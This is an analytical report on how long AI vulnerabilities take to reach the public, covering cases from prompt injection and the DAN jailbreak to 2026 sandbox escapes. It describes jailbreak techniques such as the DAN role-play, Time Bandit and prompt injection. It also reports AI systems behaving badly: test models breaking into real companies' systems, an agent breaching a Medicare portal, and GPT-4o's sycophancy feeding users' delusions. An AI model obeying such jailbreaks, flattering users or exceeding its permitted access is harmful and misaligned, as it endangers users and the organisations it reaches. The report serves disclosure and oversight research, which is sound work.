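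The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers weaknesses that haven't hurt anyone, but mostly in software other than AI. It gave the Treasury and other departments 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check the findings and help distribute patches. Participation is voluntary, and the order sets no deadline for a company to report anything.

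The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July and announced that it was already receiving reports. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order companies to make them. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, although the project could help organisations decide what to patch first.

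*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle handles software flaws discovered with AI and does not replace existing disclosure programmes or incident reporting. A bank could benefit if an AI model finds a hole in its payment software and Gold Eagle passes the report to the right vendor, but Gold Eagle is not the place to report a jailbreak for that model. It publishes flaws through the platform that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure, so the public may eventually see some of them.

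The order also invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under this voluntary arrangement, officials could learn about a weakness very early, but confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements might prevent them from telling anyone else.

The state laws could leave a similar gap between what officials know and what the public can read. If a developer reports an incident to California in February 2027, the state may not publish anything about it until January 2028, and then only in a summary that omits the developer's name. Unless a journalist reveals the incident first, the public would learn of it about eleven months after the state did, even though the developer had to report it within 15 days.

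## Case histories: from first report to public notice

Few AI vulnerabilities have a public record that includes all five dates. Records of the best-known cases usually include two or three, which is often enough to estimate the reporting lag and sometimes to explain it.

### Prompt injection, 2022

On 3 May 2022, Preamble, an AI safety startup, emailed OpenAI about a weakness in GPT-3, the language model on which OpenAI later based ChatGPT. Businesses were building products on GPT-3 by writing a standing instruction, such as "translate this into French", and adding whatever the customer typed. Preamble had found that the customer's text could override the instruction. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and, on 19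 May, suggested ways to reduce the risk.

The public heard about prompt injection in September 2022. Preamble's researchers published an academic paper, and within days, on 11 September, the data researcher Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the weakness and explained why it threatened any product that combined its own instructions with users' text in a prompt. On 15 September people discovered that they could hijack a Twitter bot that promoted remote jobs, and hundreds made it say ridiculous things until it shut down. Ars Technica published *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022) on 16 September.

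That makes the reporting lag 136 days, if Ars Technica, which writes for technology enthusiasts, counts as general press. Someone who knew only about Goodside's posts would have calculated five days. A third possible starting point is 13 May, ten days after Preamble's private email, when a Twitter user publicly wondered whether a "prompt-injection attack" on GPT-3 services might be possible. The idea attracted so little notice that Willison came up with the same name four months later.

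Officials took longer. On 14 March 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C and Paul J's blog post *ChatGPT and large language models*, which listed "injection attacks" among the models' flaws without explaining them. The NCSC published fuller guidance, David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, on 30 August 2023, nearly 16 months after Preamble's email.

Preamble had followed the usual software security practice of telling the company first, but there is no sign that it set a deadline. Under CERT/CC's 45-day rule, the details would have become public on 17 June. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* explains that GPT-3 had no quick fix, so the weakness was still there when other people found it. Willison compared it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that by sending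 commands and data to the database separately, and he hoped for something similar in GPT-3. By April 2023 he thought this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current kind of model.

Secrecy may have kept the attack from some pranksters over the summer, but it also kept it from businesses building on GPT-3, which could have taken precautions such as not letting a bot post unsupervised. In 2023, David C similarly advised designing a system so that the worst thing the model can do would be tolerable. In a comment on Schneier's *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks against AI Systems* (2022), Preamble's Jon Cefalu said he was releasing his report because the attack was widely reported in the news and people were already using it.

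The early coverage gave a reasonable idea of the severity, but it soon went out of date. Willison told Ars Technica that if only the user saw a tool's output, prompt injection might embarrass the company but was unlikely to do any other harm. Less than a year later, David C described how a bank's chatbot might read an instruction hidden in a payment and send the customer's money to a thief. By 2025 EchoLeak had shown that prompt injection could put a company's confidential documents at risk. Someone who read about the jobs bot in 2022 and nothing afterwards would have known about the weakness early but badly underestimated it. The NCSC's much later post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns that even experienced web developers don't understand the problem well.

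### DAN, a jailbreak in plain sight

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and people were jailbreaking it within days. The most famous jailbreak, DAN, short for "do anything now", told ChatGPT to play a character who ignored the rules. Its author, an engineering student who posted on Reddit as walkerspider, told Business Insider that he got the idea after seeing other users create "evil" versions of ChatGPT. He wanted a neutral version, and thought some restrictions blocked things they shouldn't.

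The date of his first success is hard to establish. In the exchange quoted on Slashdot, ChatGPT, playing DAN, said the date was 14 December 2022. Slashdot calls this answer wrong, but it was probably right or nearly right, because Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first set of instructions, by a different Reddit user, to 15 December.

CNBC covered the DAN jailbreak on 6 February 2023, 53 or 54 days after the first report, in an article preserved as Newsio's *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023). The lag would be 29 days if measured using only the forum data that Shen and colleagues collected, because their earliest large group of DAN prompts begins on 8 January.

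Any reporter could have read DAN on Reddit before Christmas. OpenAI evidently knew about it too. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* describes the company blocking one version after another while users wrote new ones. On 4 February a user posted version 5.0, which threatened the chatbot with a kind of death if it refused, and CNBC published its article two days later. ChatGPT had also become far more famous since December. This looks like gatekeeping, because reporters could have covered the weakness earlier but it made a much better story by February.

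The delay protected nobody, because the DAN prompt was public throughout. The delay probably did little harm either. According to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database, DAN told users that the CIA had killed President Kennedy and predicted the exact minute in 2045 when machines would become too clever to control. In its March 2023 post, the NCSC mentioned that people could coax models into producing toxic content, but it did not name DAN.

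### A newspaper report on the day of release

On 27 July 2023, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson released a paper on an automated way to generate jailbreaks. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety. They had developed the method on open-weight models and were surprised that the jailbreaks also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Metz (2023) covered the paper in The New York Times the same day.

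This case shows that public reporting is not always late. The paper came from a well-known university, described a vulnerability in every famous chatbot and gave examples involving bombs, so it was easy to interest an editor in it. Metz's article has interviews with the researchers, comments from three companies and photographs taken for the newspaper, so The Times almost certainly knew about the paper in advance. Other outlets covered it too, including Popular Science, which published *Researchers found a command that could 'jailbreak' chatbots like Bard and GPT* a week or so later.

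But the lag is zero only when measured from the paper's release. The researchers must have had working attacks while they tested them and wrote up the results, and the date of the first one is not public. The general idea was also much older. Metz notes that experts had spent nearly a decade trying to stop similar attacks on image recognition systems.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI heard about the attack earlier in the same week, so they had a few days at most to respond. That was enough time to block the strings of characters the researchers were about to publish, but not the method, which could produce any number of new ones. The researchers also held some strings back. A 90-day wait might have allowed more thorough repairs, but Kolter said there was no obvious solution, so the companies could easily have had the same problem after 90 days.

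### Flattery and delusion in GPT-4o

No single person finds a failure mode and decides when to publish it. Anthropic's researchers measured sycophancy in language models in 2022, so specialists knew about it long before users began to complain that GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, praised everything they wrote. Ars Technica reported those complaints on 21 April 2025. Four days later, OpenAI released an update that made the flattery much worse. Users posted screenshots of absurd compliments over the weekend, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

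On 2 May, OpenAI published an account of its mistake in releasing the sycophantic update. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. The testers therefore had some idea of the problem before the public did, but users took only a weekend to notice it after the release.

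People took longer to understand how severe the problem could be. On 4 May 2025 Rolling Stone described people who had come to believe, after long conversations with ChatGPT, that they had a spiritual mission. Its reporter had found their worried partners and relatives through a thread on Reddit. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Seven more suits followed in November, blaming ChatGPT for suicides and delusions. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different age groups.

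Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it restored an earlier version of the same model, which his parents blame for his death. Someone who followed the news in April would have quickly learned that ChatGPT had become annoyingly flattering and then that OpenAI had fixed it, and would have been falsely reassured about the danger.

The delay did not protect users, and it could have happened without anyone hiding anything. People who enjoy a chatbot's flattery have little reason to report it, and those who are losing touch with reality may be the least likely to recognise the problem. Their relatives each see only one case. A lawsuit then takes months to prepare, and the courts have not yet decided whether the states are right.

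### Time Bandit and Inception

In November 2024 the freelance security researcher David Kuszmar found a jailbreak, later called Time Bandit, that confused ChatGPT about what year it was. Heise's *ChatGPT* describes his difficulty reporting it. OpenAI referred him to the platform that handles its bug bounties, and the FBI and other US agencies showed no interest. The technology site BleepingComputer helped him try OpenAI again, without success. He then went to the CERT Coordination Center, which managed to reach the company.

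*ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (CERT Coordination Center, 2025) lists OpenAI as notified on 16 December 2024 and was published 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. Kuszmar had found the jailbreak in November, so the lag from discovery to publication was between 61 and 90 days, depending on the exact date. Kuszmar spent between a quarter and a half of that time getting someone to listen.

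When the center's staff tried the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed their request, told them it broke the rules, and then answered it anyway. In its note, the center credits OpenAI with mitigating the weakness, so the 45 days may have protected some people. But BleepingComputer found that the jailbreak still worked with a few small changes. The weeks before 16 December were wasted, since OpenAI wasn't working on a fix.

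Kuszmar also reported Inception, one of the two jailbreaks that the center made public in April 2025, 50 days after it first notified companies. The security news site The Hacker News covered it on 29 April in *New Reports Uncover Jailbreaks, Unsafe Code, and Data Theft Risks* (2025).

The dispute since then has been about whether Anthropic fixed it. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek article that cites IEEE Spectrum, gives the account of the man who reported it. He says Anthropic told him that the two of his jailbreaks that worked on Claude were "resolved", but that when he tried Inception again a few days before the company's stock market debut, the same prompts still worked. He also says that Anthropic doesn't answer his emails. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, dates the debut to 19 November 2026, so the retest took place about 20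 months after Anthropic first heard about Inception.

This is one man's account, and the Greek article's byline is "newsbot", so the claim needs an independent retest. It could be true even though FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, because Inception may not be universal.

If he is right, though, the delay was the smaller problem. The public did not know about Inception for 50 days. If people then read in the center's note that companies had changed their services to prevent it, they could have been wrongly confident about Claude for nearly 19 months.

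### One testing error and four announcements

In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. All four companies had used the same testing firm, Irregular. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test systems connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation.

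*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers in late July. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July. By the end of August, reporters had also connected Irregular to the OpenAI and Meta breaches. Google was last, confirming to Bloomberg on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems.

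Nobody may have known about the breaches for part of this time. Anthropic found the three incidents involving Claude by searching transcripts of old tests, where no one had looked for them before. It started the search because OpenAI had announced on 21 July that some of its models had escaped from a different test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The lag for Anthropic's incidents was two to three months from the breaches, or about ten days from the start of its search. It is not publicly known when Irregular first noticed them.

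Google's wait is harder to explain. It lasted seven or eight weeks from Irregular's warning, and between 110 and 140 days from the breaches. A few weeks of silence can protect a victim that is still fixing the vulnerability an intruder used, but there was little left to protect by the end of August because the other companies' breaches and Irregular's part in them were already public.

The separate announcements also made one error look like several. International Business Times' *An OpenAI Model Recently Breached Its Testing Environment, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) presented Anthropic's disclosure as another episode of AI becoming unpredictable, right after the Hugging Face case. Constantin argues that one badly configured test is a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four companies losing control of four models would be evidence of what AI can do. This is fair for the breaches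 in Irregular's tests, but not for Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Capability also matters in a misconfigured test, which is only dangerous if the model can break into real systems.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September, so the delay was between 63 and 121 days. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

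The cause of the delay depends on when OpenAI noticed the breach. If its staff knew in June, they were slow to tell the victim. If they found out in September, they had failed to monitor their own agent, which may be more worrying. Either way, during the delay the people who ran Medicare's portal couldn't check what had leaked or repair a weakness they hadn't heard about. The prime minister's reaction illustrates signal value, since the breach did little damage but suggested that OpenAI didn't have its agents under control.

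### A technique that stayed private

Pliny the Liberator became well known by posting jailbreaks openly, often on the day a new model came out. In July 2026, the month after a regulator's order suspended Claude Fable 5, Pliny decided to withhold a technique for fear that publishing it would get models banned.

This motive for secrecy differs from that of the people who shared the Anarchy prompts, who wanted their jailbreaks to keep working. It suggests that a severe official response to one jailbreak can delay news of the next. If other jailbreakers reason the same way, regulators will hear about fewer weaknesses as they start to take them more seriously.

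Withholding the technique may protect the public if nobody else finds it. But if the developers don't know about it, they can't train their models against it, and the first people to rediscover it may be criminals. Outsiders also can't tell how severe an unpublished technique is.

### The intervals side by side

In this table, "unknown" means that there is no reliable public date. Where a source gives only the month, the lag is a range.

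| Case | First known | Developer informed | Fix | General press | Official document | Reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3 May 2022 | 3 May 2022 | No complete fix | 16 September 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 136 days |
| DAN | 14 or 15 December 2022 | Unknown | Repeated partial fixes | 6 February 2023 | 14 March 2023, not by name | 53 or 54 days |
| Automated jailbreaks | Unknown, released 27 July 2023 | Earlier that week | Unknown | 27 July 2023 | Unknown | 0 days from release |
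| GPT-4o's flattery | Unknown, by 21 April 2025 | Unknown | 28 April 2025, partial | 21 April 2025 | June 2026 or earlier | Unknown, probably weeks |
| Time Bandit | November 2024 | 16 December 2024 or earlier | By 30 January 2025, partial | Unknown | 30 January 2025 | 61 to 90 days |
| Inception | Unknown, by 6 March 2025 | 6 March to 8 April 2025 | Unknown, disputed for Claude | Unknown | 25 April 2025 | Probably 50 days or more |
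| Test breaches, Anthropic | May 2026 | Late July 2026 | Unknown | By 31 July 2026 | Unknown | 61 to 91 days from the breaches |
| Test breaches, Google | May 2026 | Late July 2026 | Unknown | 18 September 2026 | Unknown | 110 to 140 days from the breaches |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, government told in September 2026 | Probably 63 days or more |
| Pliny's technique | By July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Technique unpublished | Unknown | No end date |

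An average of the last column would mean very little because the delay is measured from a different kind of event in each case. It starts with a private email for prompt injection, a public post for DAN and a break-in for Google that may have gone unnoticed at the time. The fix column has the most gaps, although readers need that date most when deciding whether to worry about a weakness today.

### Why famous cases are a biased sample

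These cases are here because they became famous, and some became famous because of the delay. Constantin's article was about the seven weeks between the first announcement and the last. If Google had confirmed its breaches on 30 July along with Anthropic, that article would not exist and the table would have one fewer long interval. Cases with short delays can also become famous, as the automated jailbreaks did, because their discoverers had newspaper coverage ready on the day.

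The detailed records are a biased sample, because a researcher whose report went smoothly has less reason to share the dates. Preamble kept and published its emails because it wanted credit for finding prompt injection first. Kuszmar's efforts are on record because he was angry that people had ignored him.

The table also tends to understate recent delays, because it was drawn up in December 2026 and includes only cases that were public by then. It would omit a weakness found in October 2026 but not publicly reported until 2028. The table therefore can't show whether delays are getting shorter.

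Famous companies are overrepresented too. Matthews reported in Newsweek that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Many had no fix yet. The researchers had bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services but did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. The headline still named Anthropic, which had listed on the stock market days earlier. The same flaws in software with no connection to a famous company might not have made the news.

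A fairer study would choose its cases before anyone knew which ones the press would cover. Researchers could take every jailbreak posted on several forums in one month, or every AI report that reached CERT/CC in a year, and follow each one for two years. If newspapers covered five of 100 jailbreaks, after an average of 40 days, a collection of famous cases would put the delay at 40 days and leave out the 95 that newspapers still hadn't covered after two years.

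## What news coverage and incident databases record

Officials and journalists can search incident databases for AI cases beyond the most famous ones. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID), while the OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. Because AIID mainly records harm and the monitor relies on news coverage, a jailbreak that hundreds of people discuss on Discord may appear in neither.

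### How the AI Incident Database admits an entry

Anyone can submit a report to AIID. Editors then apply a five-part test, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) describe in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. There must be a specific event and an identifiable AI system. The system must have helped cause the event, somebody or something must have suffered harm or nearly suffered it, and at least one source must support the account.

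A weakness that hasn't harmed anyone usually fails this test. If a paper shows that a kind of model is vulnerable to an attack, editors file the vulnerability as an "issue", a separate category for harm that has yet to happen or come to light. They normally don't count a demonstrated attack as an incident either, unless someone exploited the weakness or nearly caused harm outside the demonstration. EchoLeak, which Microsoft said had affected no customers, would probably be an issue under these rules.

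An event also usually doesn't count as near harm if the system's own safeguards prevented the damage. This excludes most cases in which a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. An attempted jailbreak that the developer's own filter caught normally wouldn't count either. If a scammer clones someone's voice and a bank employee stops the victim from sending money, the event counts because an outsider prevented the loss.

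The AI Incident Database can record an incident without a newspaper article. Editors prefer court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures, and they can use a social media post if it is the only direct evidence. The early entries relied more on web searches. According to the database's history, the researchers read promising links from the first three pages of Google results and left out some results that were hypothetical or academic or involved no real harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put the total at more than 750 incidents, with over 3,000 reports about them.

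### How the OECD's monitor works

The monitor depends entirely on published news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the articles come from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the groups each day involve AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents (actual harm) or hazards (potential harm). The larger model then classifies each article in the same way, and if the articles' labels differ from the event's, the monitor uses the most common label.

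The OECD's monitor can list a jailbreak as a hazard even if it hurt nobody, but only if a news outlet covers it. The OECD acknowledges that its entries cover only some of what happens. It is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak circulates on a forum, with no known harm and no article | An issue at most | No entry |
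| Newspapers cover a paper about the jailbreak | Usually an issue | Probably a hazard |
| A court filing shows that a thief used the jailbreak, but no newspaper notices | An incident, if someone submits the filing | No entry |
| Newspapers report the theft | An incident | An incident |

The OECD says in one place that its monitor records around 10 incidents and hazards a day and in another that it records around 30, which would be about 3,650 or 10,950 a year. Neither figure is comparable with AIID's total, because the two databases have different inclusion criteria.

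### Duplicates, doubtful labels and missing delays

News articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry in the monitor. On 5 August 2026, it added the OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), about models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that hacked into other companies' systems. Five days later, it added the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), about models from the same three companies and the Chinese developer Moonshot. The two entries seem to describe some of the same breaches, and the companies' piecemeal announcements about Irregular's tests probably contributed to the duplication. AIID's editors are supposed to attach later articles to the existing record, but they can do so only if they notice that the articles cover the same incident.

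The automated labels can also be doubtful. In April 2026 the monitor added the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) as an incident, not a hazard. Much of the evidence came from tests by experts whom AI companies had hired to test their chatbots, and those tests hurt nobody. The AI-written explanation for the label also mentions a person arrested for planning an attack after consulting AI. The arrest is a better reason to call something an incident, but it was a separate event from the tests.

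The same entry shows why the monitor's dates can't be used to measure the reporting lag. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, reports that one evening in the summer of 2025 a chatbot told one of the testers, Stanford microbiologist David Relman, how to plan a massacre. The monitor's entry is dated 29 April 2026, when the story was in the news. By then Relman had known about the problem for roughly eight to eleven months, and presumably so had the company that hired him.

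AIID records an incident date for each entry and a publication date for each report, but the incident date normally marks the harm, not the discovery of the weakness. If someone posts a jailbreak in January, a thief uses it in June and a newspaper reports the theft in July, the database would show a delay of one month instead of six. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to use the date of the first public report if they can't establish when the harm occurred or find a filing date, so those entries show no delay even if there was one.

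### What studies of AI news count

Researchers have used both databases to study which risks get attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes' shares of the coverage are rising, some are falling and others fluctuate.

The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can happen if AI news as a whole grows faster than coverage of incidents. For example, if stories about incidents doubled from 100 to 200 while all AI stories quadrupled from 1,000 to 4,000, the share would halve from 10% to 5%.

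TIME reports that since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Reports of malicious AI use, particularly for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. News outlets' choice of stories may partly explain the prominence of deepfakes, since a deepfake gives them a video to show.

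These trends can't show what share of jailbreaks the press covers, because a jailbreak that no newspaper reported may have no entry to count. Measuring that share would require a study that starts from the jailbreaks themselves.

Topic counts also don't show whose account of a risk readers get. The AI Incident Database's analysis of journalism about incidents used software to group similar reports and assign subjects to them. Finding out who is quoted takes a different kind of coding, which *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) applied to 760 articles from six British news outlets. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. If reporters still rely on companies that much, they will hear about a new model on the day it launches but may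 have to learn about its weaknesses from other sources. The study predates ChatGPT, though, and the balance may have changed.

### Checking one story against its source

CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal published an investigation on 25 July 2026 into people asking ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. Other outlets retold the story with added emphasis on tests by Cisco, which sells AI security products. The full headline of The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* also gave a success rate of 88%. *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* (Vivek, 2026) described the chatbots as "coughing up bioweapon recipes".

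The 88% comes from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report that Cisco had published on 27 May. It tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. In the conversations, between 7.89% and 88.30% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The highest rate was for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, the rate was 43.47%.

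The Next Web named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as the chatbots that Cisco had got past, but the success rate for each was nowhere near the 88% in the headline. Cisco's attacks succeeded 12% to 25% of the time against OpenAI's models, 11% to 16% against Anthropic's and 73% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The 88% covered every kind of forbidden content that Cisco tested, not biological weapons in particular, and the text of the report gives no separate figure for biology. Cisco may well have shown the Journal other conversations about biological weapons, but the 88% doesn't measure them.

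| | Cisco's report, May | The Next Web, July |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions tested | All 15 named | Companies and chatbots only |
| Number of attempts | 30,090 single prompts, and 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations | Not given |
| Usefulness of the answers | Not assessed | Not given for Cisco's tests |
| Novelty | Earlier studies cited | Not discussed |
| Fix | None reported | None for Cisco's attacks |

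The Next Web reported that experts had found some answers in real users' ChatGPT conversations "dangerously accurate", but a reader could easily assume their verdict applied to Cisco's 88% figure. The article also mentioned OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 models, which Cisco's May report did not cover. In the same month, FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak in one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Journal's investigation appeared in July, 59 days after Cisco's report. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* had covered the report on 28 May, including the sample sizes and margins of error. Cisco had also published a similar study of open-weight models in November 2025. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* named those models and gave success rates from 25.86% to 92.78%. Euronews' *Most safety precautions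 for AI tools can be bypassed* (2025) described them as the models "behind popular AI chatbots", although the OpenAI model among them was not the one that runs ChatGPT.

The Next Web's article mentions a much longer delay in one sentence. By 2024, OpenAI's internal testing had shown that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. If the Journal was the first to report this, the delay was nearly 19 months or longer. OpenAI had meanwhile rated GPT-5 as "High" for biological and chemical risk, so people who followed its safety ratings had a general warning.

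### How an attack success rate can mislead

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. It depends heavily on what the testers ask for. Suppose a model writes every rude joke it is asked for and refuses every question about weapons. Its attack success rate would be 90% on a test with 90 joke requests and 10 weapons questions, and 10% if those numbers were reversed.

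Across the 15 models Cisco tested, 46 of 75 attacks about murder succeeded, but only two of 54 attacks about bomb threats did. Conley and Chang chose many of the prompts because those prompts were good at breaking models, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often anything happens in the real world.

Cisco mostly made five attacks per model in each category, so a single success changes a model's score in that category by 20 percentage points. If one of the five attacks succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Each model's overall score is much more precise because it is based on several hundred attacks.

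A low rate can be falsely reassuring. If each attempt independently has an 8% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

A newspaper that prints "8%" without explaining that it means 8% of attempts succeed may leave readers thinking the model is safe from 92% of attackers. An attacker can try more than once, although real attempts aren't independent and a developer may ban the account before the tenth attempt.

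The method of attack can change which model looks safest. Cisco's single prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.74% of the time, while its attacks in conversation succeeded 24.68% of the time. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the rate fell from about 64% to 29%. Depending on the test cited, a reporter could truthfully write that GPT-5.4 was more than 20 times as resistant as Nova Lite or only slightly more resistant.

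Cisco also tested the models without the filters that a company may add in a product. As with AISI's compliance rates, a success in Cisco's scoring doesn't show that the answer was accurate or useful.

### Why a newspaper may wait

A reporter who receives an alarming transcript has to check that it is genuine, find an expert who can judge it and give the company time to reply. These checks can change the story. SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the transcripts from Relman and others by saying that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Experts added that an attack would still take a lot of skill. To determine how much a chatbot helps, researchers would have to compare novices who use it with novices who have only the internet, which no newsroom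 can do before a deadline.

Publishing can also spread an attack, as the evidence on full disclosure of software flaws suggests. This is a good reason to leave out the method but a weaker one to delay the whole story. In *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, Vallance (2026) reported for the BBC in September that the security company Mindgard had jailbroken two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Readers also learned that Mindgard had discovered the problem in July and that Moonshot was conducting a review. They could avoid those models without knowing how Mindgard had jailbroken them.

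Most jailbreaks aren't newsworthy. The 2023 collection contains 1,405, an average of three or four a day, and many are variations on one another. Covering them all would bore readers and make the dangerous ones harder to notice. Editors can reasonably ignore another version of DAN, but they need a way to recognise a jailbreak that is different, and a success rate alone isn't enough for that.

These reasons may explain why the Journal's investigation took until July, since the paper had to check private conversations and internal warnings. But they don't explain why The Next Web left out Cisco's model versions and sample sizes, which had been public for two months and would not have helped anyone build a weapon.

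## Surveys and experiments on how people judge AI risk

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in 2025 and 2026, and a few researchers have tested how people's views change after they read or hear about its risks. Most of this work is about AI in general, and very little is about whether a particular chatbot's safeguards work.

### How worried Americans are

In late September 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports these results from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", compared with 54% of Republicans.

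The overall figure had barely changed since February, when 63% gave the same answer in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Only 2% told Pew that AI was advancing too slowly, and 16% weren't sure. YouGov (2026) asked similar questions in two polls about three weeks apart. In the first, in early May, 71% said AI was moving too fast. The overall figure must have been lower in the second, because 71% of Democrats gave that answer but only 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents did. A difference of a few points between two polls may therefore come from the wording or from chance.

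Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide to trends:

| Pollster and answer | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, "more concerned than excited" about AI in daily life | 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 | 52% in June 2026 |
| Gallup, AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac, AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Little different in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
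| Reuters/Ipsos, AI has a negative impact on society | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |

The Pew Research Center (2026) figures are essentially flat. The increase that Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes could be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and if August's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is about 4:

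√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2

Gallup (2026) reports larger changes, but they don't follow the news about vulnerabilities. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good fell by nine points, even though newspapers covered automated jailbreaks and EchoLeak in that period. Many people started using chatbots in those years, and their own experience may have influenced them more than news about jailbreaks.

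In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a researcher left Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Even after these events, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the public's expectations of harm had changed little since its March poll, which had already reported that views were souring.

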